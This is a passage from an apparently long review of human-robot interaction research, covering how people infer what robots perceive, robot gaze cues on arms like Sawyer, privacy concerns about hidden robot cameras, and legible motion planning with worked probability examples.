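A later study fits that explanation. *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (2025) reports two experiments by psychologists in Germany, who used a robot with a box-shaped body on wheels and a head that clearly faced one way. They expected it to interfere with people's counting less than a human figure would. In the first experiment, with 120 people, the robot interfered with reaction times less than a male figure did (standardised effects of 0.17 and 0.43), but the difference was not statistically significant.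 In the second, with 113 people and a female figure, the corresponding effects were 0.32 and 0.38. The robot was much less human-like than Xiao's humanoid, yet it had an effect and Xiao's did not, which is difficult to explain if overall human-likeness determines the effect.

Together, the experiments suggest that people need some sign of which way a machine is facing. Either a human-like head or a camera on a pole can provide one.

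### What a 5 ms effect can show

In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, people took an average of 493 ms to respond when the square's position matched the key from the black circle's point of view and 498 ms when it didn't, a difference of about 1%. Response times varied much more between participants, with a standard deviation of about 70 ms. The researchers could still detect the difference because they compared each person's averages for the two kinds of response, each based on about 160 responses. Across the 36 people, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .007).

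An effect of this kind can show that the figure's orientation influenced participants' choice of key, even though they had instructions to ignore its movements. The length of the delay does not measure how much perspective taking occurred. Hu's camera-headed robots produced delays of 5 to 10 ms in one task and more than 100 ms in the other, mostly because the tasks differ so much.

The effect can't show that anyone considered what the black circle saw. It also can't show whether people would judge a robot's view correctly, because the circle sees nothing and the task therefore has no correct answer about its view. A person who presses a key 5 ms slower has not necessarily formed a belief that would help them predict a robot's next move.

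Even less evidence comes from live encounters. In their 2024 review, Currie and colleagues knew of one study with robots physically in the room, and it did not demonstrate perspective taking. They proposed a test in which a participant sits at a table beside the robot Pepper and judges whether projected letters are normal or mirror-reversed. If people take Pepper's viewpoint, they should recognise a letter faster when it is turned towards the robot.

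Currie and colleagues also report that robots on a screen affected people's dot counts equally whether a light showed the robots were on or off. A robot that is switched off perceives nothing, so participants were responding to the direction it faced, not to what it could see. In a review of perspective taking, Samuel et al. (2022) similarly argue that the view people attribute to someone else comes more from their own experience than from what the other actually perceives. People judging what a robot sees would therefore draw on their experience of human vision.

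This assumption also seems to affect how people talk. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, asked people to describe where things were to an imaginary human or an imaginary robot. Speakers chose between their own viewpoint and the listener's in the same way for both. Because the robots were imaginary, the study doesn't show whether a real one would have understood.

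### The perceptual belief problem

Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke call the difficulty of judging what a robot has perceived the "perceptual belief problem". In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, they argue that people can't make sense of a robot's behaviour unless they can reliably judge its perceptual beliefs. Most people don't understand how robots perceive, so they struggle to talk to a robot about objects or to adapt with it when something changes. An explanation such as "I went round the chair" is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether the robot had noticed the chair.

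Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See What I See?*, tested 155 people in what they describe as the first systematic study of this ability. They adapted the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that someone can be wrong about where an object is. Participants watched a video of the robot Pepper with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in the left basket, drew a curtain in front of Pepper, and silently moved the ball to the right basket. The experimenter then asked Pepper where the ball was, and Pepper answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded whether participants looked towards Pepper's left or right arm before it moved, which indicated where they expected Pepper to point.

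In practice trials without a curtain, 20 of the 22 viewers who looked towards an arm looked towards the correct one, so they assumed that Pepper could see the ball. With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 looked to the left, where the ball had been. They evidently assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. With a transparent shower curtain, four of ten looked to the left and six to the right, which is close to chance.

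Thellman and Ziemke infer that people will have trouble predicting robots whose senses differ from human ones. But the viewers weren't necessarily wrong about Pepper, which had no working vision in the videos. An ordinary colour camera can't see through a blackout curtain, so the assumption that Pepper couldn't would have been correct for many real robots. It was also reasonable to be unsure about the transparent curtain, because some depth sensors miss clear plastic that a person would see. And ten gazes are too few to establish that people were evenly split, since six out of ten is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten expecting Pepper to see through the curtain.

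The hearing experiment is harder to use because the paper's method and results contradict each other. Thirty new viewers saw the same blackout curtain, but the containers now made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out that the ball had moved. All eight usable gazes went to the left arm. According to the paper's description of the method, a look to the left means the viewer thinks the robot could not hear the move, but in the results section the same eight gazes are evidence that viewers thought it could.

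The ball started on the left, so the definition follows from the set-up, and the mistake must be in either the count or the conclusion. If the count is right, people assumed the robot could hear less than a human could, and the experiment counts against the paper's claim that people strongly assume robots perceive as humans do. Without a correction, the experiment supports neither view.

### Learning by watching and by being told

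Thellman and Ziemke also tested whether people could learn about a robot whose senses were not human-like. The 60 viewers from the curtain experiment watched five trials. Pepper always pointed to the right place when it was behind the blackout curtain, as if it could see through the cloth, and to the wrong place when it was behind the transparent one. The share of correct predictions rose from .26 on the first trial to .64 on the second, and was .73, .75 and .69 on the last three.

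The first figure comes from the curtain experiment, in which two of the 13 people who saw the blackout curtain and four of the ten who saw the transparent one correctly predicted what Pepper did next. The figure is below the .50 expected from guessing because the experimenters had scripted the robot to defy human-like expectations. Most of the improvement came after a single demonstration, and about three in ten predictions were still wrong at the end.

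This is encouraging for anyone who shares a home or workshop with a robot, but it is unclear what the viewers learned. Pepper was always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so a viewer could predict it by noticing that rule, without forming any idea of what it could see. To find out whether viewers had learned more than the rule, an experimenter would have to change the situation, for instance by replacing the curtain with a wooden board, and check whether their predictions changed sensibly.

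In the last experiment, 32 viewers read a sentence or two about the robot's abilities before each of three trials, such as that it could see through things that are opaque to humans. Another 33 viewers read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .106). On the blackout trial alone, the share of correct predictions was 42 percentage points higher in the informed group, which was significant (p = .020).

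Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may not help much, but their experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a gain of 19 points, which would be well worth having. The significant result in one of the three trials also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The same shortage of data affects the whole study. Only 38% of trials produced a usable eye movement, so the results describe a minority of the viewers. Those who looked towards an arm early may have had the firmest expectations. Asking people where the robot would point would have given an answer from everyone, but it would also have given them time to reason about it.

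The study's larger limitation for the question of bodies is that every viewer saw the same robot, Pepper, so it can't show whether a plain box with a lens would have made viewers more cautious. Thellman and Ziemke expect similar results with other robots, partly because decades of false-belief research have found that it makes little difference whether the character is a doll, a drawing or a real person. If they are right, people would assume human-like sight in a robot of almost any shape, and a human-like body would not be the cause of the error. The researchers planned later work to test whether appearance matters.

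### The cup outside the camera's view

A robot that sees less than a person causes trouble in ordinary situations. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) note in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* that people have a horizontal field of view of more than 180 degrees, while Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees and the camera on Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, covers 54.

Suppose the kitchen robot has Pepper's camera in its head and is facing straight ahead. Its view extends 27.2 degrees to each side, while a human helper's extends about 90. If the cup is 60 degrees to the left, the helper would at least notice something there out of the corner of an eye, but the robot's camera wouldn't capture it. The robot would have to turn its head nearly 33 degrees to bring the cup to the edge of the picture. At one metre, the camera's view is only about 1.03 metres wide, so much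 of an ordinary kitchen counter is out of view at any moment.

The person at the table, who sees the robot's face from the side, may feel sure that the cup is in front of it. They have taken the robot's position into account but assumed that it sees as a human would. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people without a visual aid were right only 66% of the time when judging whether Pepper could see particular objects on a table.

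In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Yanco and Phillips showed 366 people a video in which someone asked a robot for a cup just out of its reach and the robot failed to hand it over. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, turned its head to the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup. In half of the versions it also shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation whichever version they saw. A repeat of the study 15 months later, also with 366 people, supported the same main conclusions.

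*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) reports how 372 participants interpreted a Baxter robot's behavior without being told that the cup was slightly too far away. Many took its headshake for disobedience and found the purpose of its arm movements unclear. About 26% wanted an explanation because the failure was not what they had expected. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, could do it, or would do it correctly.

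Wang and colleagues, including Han, later wrote that the cup in this research was out of view as well as out of reach, and that participants had assumed the robot had a human field of view. But Han and Yanco give only reach as the cause of the failure. The robot turned its head to the cup in four of the six versions, so a narrow field of view is a poor explanation of why those versions confused people. The cup study is good evidence that people can't tell from a robot's movements why it has failed. Wang's own experiment is more useful as evidence about field of view, because the researchers asked people directly what Pepper could see.

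Wang and colleagues also point out that a wrong assumption affects how people word their requests. Someone who knows the robot's view is narrow might say "the cup on the left", which tells it where to turn. Someone who thinks the cup is already in view will say "the cup". If the robot then looks right first, they will wonder why it is ignoring something so obvious.

Turning the head solves the problem only if the robot stores what it sees. Some robots maintain a world model, a record of objects and their positions, so they can go back to a cup they saw a minute ago. Many of the vision-language-action models described earlier keep no such record, but a person who saw the robot's head pass the cup would naturally assume the robot knows where the cup is.

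The two kinds of robot would also behave differently if someone moved the cup while they were looking away. The robot with a world model would have a false perceptual belief and might reach for the old place, while the robot without a memory would have no belief about the cup and would need to look again. The two could look identical from the table, even in the angle of their heads, so an observer who had adopted their viewpoint perfectly would still not know which behaviour to expect.

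### Sensors that the eyes do not reveal

People can also assume that a robot sees less than it does. The kitchen robot with a camera in its chest can turn its face away from someone and keep filming them. Another robot might have cameras on all sides and see everyone in the room, including people behind it.

Some robots also collect different information than human eyes do. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson, Tidd and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Kinect, released in 2010, made it easier for researchers to get sensors that record distance as well as colour. Many depth sensors supply their own infrared light, so they can work in a dark room. A robot with such a sensor could still detect a person after the lamp is switched off, when a human visitor could not.

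What a robot knows may also include what a remote operator knows. In the experiments described earlier, hidden operators ran both iCub's conversations and Pepper's arguments, and participants saw only the robot. An operator who steers a household robot through a difficult task can recognise a face, read a letter on the table and remember it the next day, even if the robot's own software can do none of these things. An observer who had correctly learned the software's limits would then underestimate what the operator could see and remember.

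Legal scholars and philosophers call such mismatches "dishonest anthropomorphism". *Block that metaphor* (2018) traces the idea to *Averting Robot Eyes*, a law review article by Margo Kaminski, Matthew Rueben, Bill Smart and Cindy Grimm. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed it in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which classifies the ways a robot's human-like features can mislead people and the harms that may follow. They wanted designers to use the classification in privacy by design, the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the start.

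Part of their argument rests on boundary management theory, which concerns how people control others' access to them. At home, people close a door, lower their voice or wait until a visitor has looked away. These habits work only if people can tell when someone is watching. A robot that lowers its eyelids while its chest camera keeps recording misleads them, and they may relax when they would want to be careful. Under the principle of honest anthropomorphism, a robot that closes its eyes would also have to stop recording.

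The word "dishonest" suggests an intention to deceive, and *Block that metaphor* raises concerns about intentions. It describes a household robot as an extension of its manufacturer into people's private space and asks readers to imagine one made by Facebook. But the same mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive. An engineer may put the camera in the chest because it is steadier there, while a colleague adds eyes because customers like them. The person in the room loses the same privacy either way, so a rule against only deliberate deception would miss much of the problem.

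Leong and Selinger's argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often people misjudge what a robot in their home is recording. Thellman and Ziemke's blackout curtain experiment gives it some indirect support, since people who assume a robot has human limits in that experiment may also assume it can't see them when its back is turned. But the experiment involved a ball, not the viewers' own privacy, so this inference goes beyond what it tested. A direct test would ask people in a room with a robot when they thought it could see them, and compare their answers with the recordings.

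Experience is also less likely to correct this error. When the robot fails to fetch a cup from the left of the counter, the person learns that it didn't see the cup. Thellman and Ziemke's viewers improved after watching a single surprising response. But a robot that films someone through a camera in its back may behave exactly as it would without the camera, so the person could live with it for years without seeing anything that would change their mind.

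## Robot eyes as signals of the next action

Eyes that reveal nothing about a robot's sensors could still help people predict its movements. Suppose the kitchen robot's drawn eyes turn to the cup a second before its arm moves, and the arm always goes where the eyes pointed. The person at the table can then tell where the arm will go without knowing where the camera is. In the experiments above, a robot's gaze could prompt people to take its viewpoint, but predicting a reach from gaze is a different skill. Psychologists in Berlin have tested this skill using simple eyes on the screen of an industrial robot arm.

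### Why attention follows eyes

People tend to shift their attention in the direction they see someone else look, which psychologists call gaze cueing. Schmitz, Strauss and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional cueing*, trace the usual test to the psychologist Michael Posner. A participant looks at a cue in the centre of a screen. A fraction of a second later a target, such as a letter, appears to one side, and the participant presses a key as fast as possible. Posner's cues were arrows that pointed to the correct side 80% of the time, so participants had reason to follow them. Friesen and Kingstone later used drawn faces whose eyes looked left or right at random, so the gaze did not predict where the target would appear. People still responded faster when the target appeared where the eyes were looking.

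People who follow a useless cue are probably not doing so on purpose. Eyes appeal to robot designers mainly for this reason, since a worker who is busy assembling something could pick up the robot's direction without stopping to think about it. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023) argue in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* that arrows may not work as well, because people have to interpret them actively, which takes mental effort.

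The evidence for that difference is weak. Schmitz and colleagues showed 16 people drawings of faces and closely matched arrows. They responded about 11 ms faster when the cue pointed at the target than when it was neutral, with no significant difference between faces and arrows. In *Partially Different Mechanisms of Social and Nonsocial Attention*, Yeung and Han (2026) tested 39 young adults twice, three weeks apart. Responses were 22 to 27 ms faster when the cue pointed towards the target than away from it, and eyes and arrows again had almost the same effect.

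Eyes and arrows seem to differ in other ways. In a second experiment by Schmitz and colleagues, the target always appeared on the side opposite the cue, so participants benefited from directing their attention away from the cued side. They benefited more reliably when the cue was an arrow, which suggests that gaze is harder to override. *Eye-Gaze direction triggers a more specific attentional orienting compared to arrows* (Chacón-Candia, Lupiáñez and colleagues, 2023) reports that eyes direct attention to a more precise place than arrows do. A robot's eyes might therefore be better than an arrow at picking out one cup among several, but people might also find the eyes harder to ignore when they point at the wrong cup.

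Studies of whether robot faces shift people's attention have had mixed results. According to the review *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* (2019), one team found no reflexive shift of attention with two robots, although it used only eight cued trials. Another found that the head of the Nao robot shifted attention as much as a human's. A third found that the effect of a single robot face depended on whether people believed a program or a person was controlling it.

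### Making a robot look before it reaches

A robot's program has to choose a target before it can plan the arm's path. To make the robot look first, the designer sends the target's position to the eyes and briefly delays the arm.

If the eyes can physically move, a gaze controller turns them and the neck towards a given point in space. Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *At first sight*, used such a controller on the humanoid iCub, and estimated how long a human eye movement would take from a published formula:

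T = 37 ms + 2.7 ms × |α|

Here α is the angle of the movement in degrees. A turn of 60 degrees takes 37 + 162 = 199 ms, which they rounded to 200.

They then varied the timing and showed videos of the robot to 34 people. Movements that took 300 to 500 ms, slower than a human's, were rated slightly more human-like than movements that took 100 to 300 ms (2.25 against 2.12 on a scale from 0 to 5). But people looked at the eyes for longer at a time when the movements were faster, so the timing that looks most human may not be the best for directing attention.

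The Berlin experiments used Sawyer, a one-armed factory robot whose eyes are only pictures on a screen. The arm moves the same way when the screen is black. The experimenters fixed the order of targets in advance, so the eyes showed where the arm would go but not what the robot had perceived.

If a kitchen robot has to find a cup with its camera, eyes that turn to the counter are some evidence that its software has located something there, but they don't show that it has located the cup. If the software has mistaken a jar for the cup, the eyes will turn to the jar just as quickly, and a person watching will correctly predict that the robot will reach for the jar.

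### Choosing the eyes

In the first study of the Berlin series, *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes*, Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022) tested 184 people online. They compared arrows and photographed human eyes with two abstract eye designs, one made of large pixels and one resembling the crosshair of a gunsight. Both designs kept a visible pupil and white but had cleaner lines and stronger contrast than a photograph. People responded fastest to the abstract eyes, and showing one eye or two made no difference.

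The 2023 study repeated the comparison in a laboratory with 39 people and an eye tracker, but no robot. Participants saw a drawn room with a display on its back wall, and the cue on the display turned towards one of eight positions. After 420 ms a small F or T appeared, and participants pressed a key to identify it. The letter appeared in the position the cue had turned towards on about 80% of trials. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

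| Cue | Key press, letter where the cue pointed | Key press, letter elsewhere | Start of eye movement, letter where the cue pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 694 | 824 | 287 |
| Pixel eyes | 683 | 802 | 268 |
| Crosshair eyes | 642 | 781 | 273 |
| Photographed eyes | 725 | 900 | 293 |

Onnasch and colleagues conclude that the abstract eyes shifted attention most efficiently and seem to do so by reflex. However, the abstract eyes led to significantly faster key presses only when compared with the photographs. For the start of the eye movement, only the pixel eyes and the photographs differed significantly. Neither the abstract eyes nor the pixel eyes were significantly better than arrows on either measure.

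The results also don't look much like a reflex. The cue was right 80% of the time, so participants had a good reason to follow it deliberately. And if people can't help following a cue, a misleading one should slow them down, but key presses were faster with the abstract eyes even when the letter appeared elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to explain. The groups may have differed in general speed, since each cue had its own group of only 9 to 11 people after the pandemic forced the team to halve the planned sample. Judging by the reported statistics, the team also seems to have treated each person's two averages as if they came from different people, which would make the differences between cues look more certain than they are.

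The study does support the claim that simple drawn eyes direct attention well and that a designer gains nothing by making them look real.

### From looking sooner to predicting sooner

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, ran the test with a real robot, Sawyer. Each of 42 participants sat opposite Sawyer, which had six coloured squares on a table in front of it. On each trial, the robot's arm took six seconds to reach one square, and the participant tapped the matching colour on a tablet as soon as they could predict the target. A quick answer left more time for a memory task that followed. Sawyer's screen showed eyes to 14 participants and arrows to another 14, and stayed black for the other 14. The eyes or arrows turned to the target one second before the arm started moving.

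Participants who first saw eyes looked at the correct square about 0.4 seconds sooner than those who saw a black screen. The difference was significant in the first and third of three blocks of trials. But the participants who saw eyes did not choose the square significantly sooner, and neither cue affected trust.

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch then revised the experiment and ran it twice, with 42 new people each time (*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, 2026). The table compares average times in seconds from the start of a trial. The 2025 prediction times are for the last block only.

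| Experiment | Measure | Eyes | Arrows | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First look at target | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.30 |
| 2025 | Prediction | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.18 |
| 2026, first | First look at target | 2.51 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 2026, first | Prediction | 3.71 | 4.08 | 4.36 |
| 2026, second | First look at target | 2.48 | 2.59 | 3.04 |
| 2026, second | Prediction | 3.58 | 3.80 | 4.15 |

This time the eyes helped people predict the robot's next action as well as guiding where they looked. The benefit was greatest in the first six trials of the second block, when people who saw eyes chose the correct square sooner than people who saw no cue, by 0.89 seconds in the first experiment and 0.72 seconds in the second. In the first experiment, people who saw eyes were somewhat less accurate (88% correct, compared with 95% in the other two groups), so some of their speed may have come from guessing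 early. In the second, accuracy was about 95% in every group, and people who saw eyes were still faster.

Four changes could explain why the 2026 results were better. In 2025 the researchers didn't tell participants what the cues meant, because they expected people to use them automatically. The eyes also glanced at the target, followed the arm for 0.6 seconds and then returned to the target, a pattern meant to look natural. Some participants were still looking at the tablet during the first glance and may have missed it. Others couldn't tell whether the eyes were pointing at the front or the back row of squares, so they waited for the arm to confirm their guess.

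In the 2026 study, the researchers first explained the cues to participants and showed them a demonstration. The robot's eyes stayed on the target while its arm reached for it, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between looking at a near square and a far one. In the 2025 study, 10 of the 28 people who had a cue said they never used it. In the 2026 study, the figures were four and two.

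The researchers made all four changes together, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. People also made faster predictions in an earlier experiment in the series, in which the eyes stayed on the target. This suggests that the wandering gaze was part of the problem in 2025. The contrast between the years is also not clear-cut. In the last block of 2025, people who saw eyes were 0.26 seconds faster than people without a cue, but groups of 14 are too small to show whether a difference of that size is real.

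The 2025 result is still evidence that human-like features can need explanation. When people were given no instructions, the eyes drew their attention to the right square, but 11 of the 14 people who saw the eyes said they had never used them or had used them only sometimes. The most faithful gaze also did not work best, as the eyes pointed at the exact coordinates of the target and participants found this harder to read than the researchers had hoped.

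Arrows also helped a little in 2026, and no single comparison showed significantly faster predictions with eyes than with arrows. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch pooled the two experiments, eyes had a small advantage over arrows before any errors occurred (p = .044), but they warn against generalising from only two studies. They also suggest that eyes might work better on a table than on a flat screen because people may read depth from a gaze but tend to take an arrow as pointing left or right.

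### When the eyes point the wrong way

Halfway through the second block of each experiment, the cue pointed to the wrong square on two trials in a row. In 2025, only 9 of the 28 people with a cue noticed, and their predictions did not slow down. In 2026, when most people were using the cues, 25 of 28 noticed in the first experiment and 22 of 28 in the second.

Over the next six trials, predictions became slower in both the eyes group and the arrows group, and the eyes group no longer had a significant advantage over the group with no cue. Participants now looked at the arm for longer, presumably to check the cue against the movement, which was sensible because the cue had just been wrong twice. This slowed them down, but they were still no slower than people who had never had a cue.

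In the last block, where the cues were always right, people who saw eyes again made the fastest predictions on average, but the overall difference between the three groups fell just short of significance in both experiments. The pooled effect of eyes compared with no cue was r = .43 before the errors and r = .28 across all the trials after them, where 0 means no effect.

Trust followed a similar course. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the robot with eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 in the first experiment and from 3.82 to 2.54 in the second, then recovered to about 3.4 in both. Trust in the robot with arrows fell less, from 4.14 to 3.18 and from 3.96 to 3.14, and recovered to 3.93 in both. The researchers did not directly test whether the errors reduced trust more when the robot had eyes. They found no significant difference between trust before the errors and at the end, but with only 14 people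 per group, a small lasting loss could easily go undetected.

The comparison of prediction times covers the six trials before the errors and the six after them, but not the two misleading trials. Misleading signals are dangerous in a workshop because a person who trusts the robot's eyes may put a hand where the arm is about to go. If gaze is harder to override than an arrow, as Schmitz's experiment suggests, eyes could be riskier than arrows when they mislead, but none of the experiments in the series measured this.

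### Eyes that follow the hand

Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, reported much less favourable results for robot eyes. In virtual reality, 38 people took tools from a simulated Baxter robot with its eyes switched on or off. Trust was only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale with the eyes on. The task also took longer with the eyes on, especially when the robot stood further away, and participants' pupils were smaller.

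The researchers interpret the smaller pupils and slower work as signs that people were less comfortable with the eyes, and some participants said they disliked being watched. But the pupil result is hard to interpret. Pupils were larger when the robot was close enough to hit the participant, a situation unlikely to be comfortable. The pupils may also have shrunk because the robot's screen was lit when the eyes were on. The evidence for slower work is not strong either (p = .045).

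The more important difference from the Berlin experiments is that Baxter's eyes followed its hand as the hand moved, rather than turning to the tool or the handover point beforehand. A sound announced the start of each reach, and the robot chose its left or right arm at random. Anyone who could see the hand learned nothing more from the eyes. Pilacinski and colleagues ask whether a more informative gaze would have helped.

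Their result is compatible with the Berlin findings because it concerns decorative eyes. It suggests that such eyes do little for trust and may distract people from the work. The Berlin eyes helped when they gave people information roughly a second earlier than the arm did.

### One human feature on an industrial arm

Sawyer still looked like an industrial arm when its screen showed eyes. Participants rated how human it looked from 0 to 100, and the average was below 18 in every group in all three experiments. The eyes helped participants but did not significantly change these ratings.

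The experiments support borrowing a particular human feature when it serves a purpose, but not copying the rest of the body, which they never varied. A humanoid could turn its head and eyes to the cup before reaching, and a wheeled robot could give the same signal with eyes on a screen. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* (2025) points out that gaze cues don't necessarily need a physical robot, and that a company could build them into a cheaper virtual assistant.

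A humanoid with cameras in its head has to turn its head to see, so its gaze doesn't always show what it will reach for next. While reaching for a cup, it may look at a kettle to avoid knocking it over, then at the edge of the counter, and a person who has learned that its gaze shows the next target will predict the wrong reach each time. Sawyer's drawn eyes can stay on the cup throughout, because the robot doesn't need them to see. A designer could give a humanoid separate drawn eyes for signalling, but people would then have to learn which of its head and eye movements to ignore.

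People can misread the movements of even a plain robot arm. Sawyer's joints made it approach some squares along a curve, and in a 2025 study one participant thought it was "faking" a move towards the wrong square, while others said it had decided at the last moment. A humanoid has many more joints, so it may give people more movements to misread. To find out whether a humanoid body adds anything to the signal from the eyes, an experimenter would have to put the same eyes, with the same timing, on a humanoid and on an arm like Sawyer, and compare how soon people predict where each robot will reach.

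## Reading a goal from movement

The participant who thought Sawyer was "faking" a move was inferring the robot's goal from its path. People have to rely on the path when a robot has no eyes or its eyes point the wrong way. Roboticists have a method for choosing paths that make the goal easier to infer. It works for an arm of any shape, so it also helps show what a human-like arm might add.

### A model of the observer

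*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposed a model of how people infer a goal from movement, which much later work has borrowed. It starts from psychology's principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Suppose a hand has started at S and reached Q, and could be heading for any of several goals. The observer judges how inefficient a path is by some measure, such as its length. The model calls this measure the path's cost, and the probability the observer gives a path falls exponentially as its cost rises.

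Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the observer's belief in each goal G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)) × P(G)

C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the same for the start. P(G), the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The formula rates a goal as likely if the movement so far would be a sensible start to a trip there. An exact calculation would add up every route the hand might take, but the formula approximates this using only the best one.

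The legibility of a whole path is the observer's average belief in the true goal, G*, with more weight on early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The predictability score, exp(−C), depends only on C, the cost of the complete path, because the observer already knows the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still treats legibility and predictability as separate measures that can conflict.

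### Two cups on a counter

In this example, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0). The cup it is going to fetch is at (3, 4) on the right, and another cup is at (−3, 4) on the left, so both are 5 units away. Movements are scored by length, with shorter ones scoring better, and both cups seem equally likely to be the target at first. The hand moves one unit, either straight towards the right-hand cup, to (0.6, 0.8), or sideways, to (1, 0).

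| Step | Straight, to (0.6, 0.8) | Sideways, to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 1 | 1 |
| Distance left to right cup | 4 | √20 = 4.47 |
| Distance left to left cup | √23.2 = 4.82 | √32 = 5.66 |
| Exponent for right cup | −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 | −1 − 4.47 + 5 = −0.47 |
| Exponent for left cup | −1 − 4.82 + 5 = −0.82 | −1 − 5.66 + 5 = −1.66 |
| Exponentials (right, left) | 1 and 0.44 | 0.62 and 0.19 |
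| Belief in right cup | 1 ÷ 1.44 = 0.69 | 0.62 ÷ 0.81 = 0.77 |

The sideways start makes the observer surer that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup, and it lengthens the trip by only about 9%, from 5 units to 1 + 4.47 = 5.47. If the hand moves at a constant speed and each moment is weighted by the time remaining, the straight path has a legibility of about 0.77 and the detour about 0.81. The detour's advantage comes early, and after three units of movement the observer is slightly surer with the straight path (0.96 versus 0.95) because the hand is closer to the cup.

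The ranking reverses for predictability. Someone who already knows which cup the robot is heading for should find the straight path about 1.6 times as probable as the detour, since exp(−5) ÷ exp(−5.47) is about 1.6. The two measures differ because the straight path begins in a direction that is also fairly efficient for reaching the left-hand cup. Moving sideways is inefficient for either cup, but much more so for the left one, and the observer infers the goal by comparing the two.

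The cost so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels out when the observer compares them, and a strange movement never counts in the model as a sign that something is wrong. If the hand went ten units to the right, twice the distance to the cup, the calculated probability that it was reaching for the right-hand cup would be 0.996. A real person would probably think the robot had broken down or was doing something else.

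In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how inefficient the path could be, so that the robot exaggerates its movement only as far as their model still describes how people infer its goal. They called the permitted range a trust region.

### How real observers compare

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the cap with videos of a moving dot that could be heading for either of two goals. They used data from 297 people, each of whom saw one path and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately as the cap rose from zero to 40, but raising it further, up to 320, brought no more benefit.

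Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They guessed the dot's goal correctly more often, and with more confidence, when exaggeration was capped at 40 than when there was no exaggeration or the cap was 320. With the cap at 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

A larger experiment, with 432 people, compared three characters reaching for one of two objects. The characters were a dot, a wheeled research robot with two arms called HERB, and a person whose head the researchers had cropped from the video. Each character reached directly in one version and with an exaggerated motion in the other. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, people averaged 6.75 with the exaggerated reach and 5.73 with the direct one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so the benefit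 of exaggerating was small.

The exaggerated reach seemed to help less when a human made it, although the difference between the characters was not statistically significant. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach lowers their confidence. If they are right, a robot with a very human-like arm would confuse people at a lower level of exaggeration than a plain machine would.

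The same study also has some evidence in favour of a human body. Before watching, some participants drew the path they expected. For the dot and the human, they mostly drew a straight line. For HERB, some drew a straight line and others a detour, and the supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one.

The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object. Another thought it would be more careful than a human, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time because it wasn't flexible enough to reach naturally. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

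People seem to agree more about how a human will reach than about how an unfamiliar robot will, and a robot that moved like a human could benefit from that. But people also agreed about the dot, which has no body. They may have disagreed about HERB because its arms are complicated and unfamiliar, in which case a simpler machine might avoid the problem as well as a humanoid would.

### Human timing

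A robot's timing can be human-like even if its shape isn't. When a person reaches for something, the hand speeds up smoothly, moves fastest about halfway and slows down again. The usual description of this pattern is the minimum-jerk model. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the model assumes that the hand keeps the total squared jerk as small as possible. *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions* writes the quantity as

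J = ∫ |d³r/dt³|² dt

where r is the position of the hand and the integral covers the whole movement. For a straight reach that starts and ends at rest, the solution is

x = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where D is the distance and τ is the fraction of the time that has passed. The top speed is 1.875 times the average. A hand that covers 40 cm in one second, for example, passes the halfway point at 75 cm per second. Robot arms often use a trapezoidal profile instead, which means that the motors speed up at a constant rate, run at a steady speed and then slow down at a constant rate.

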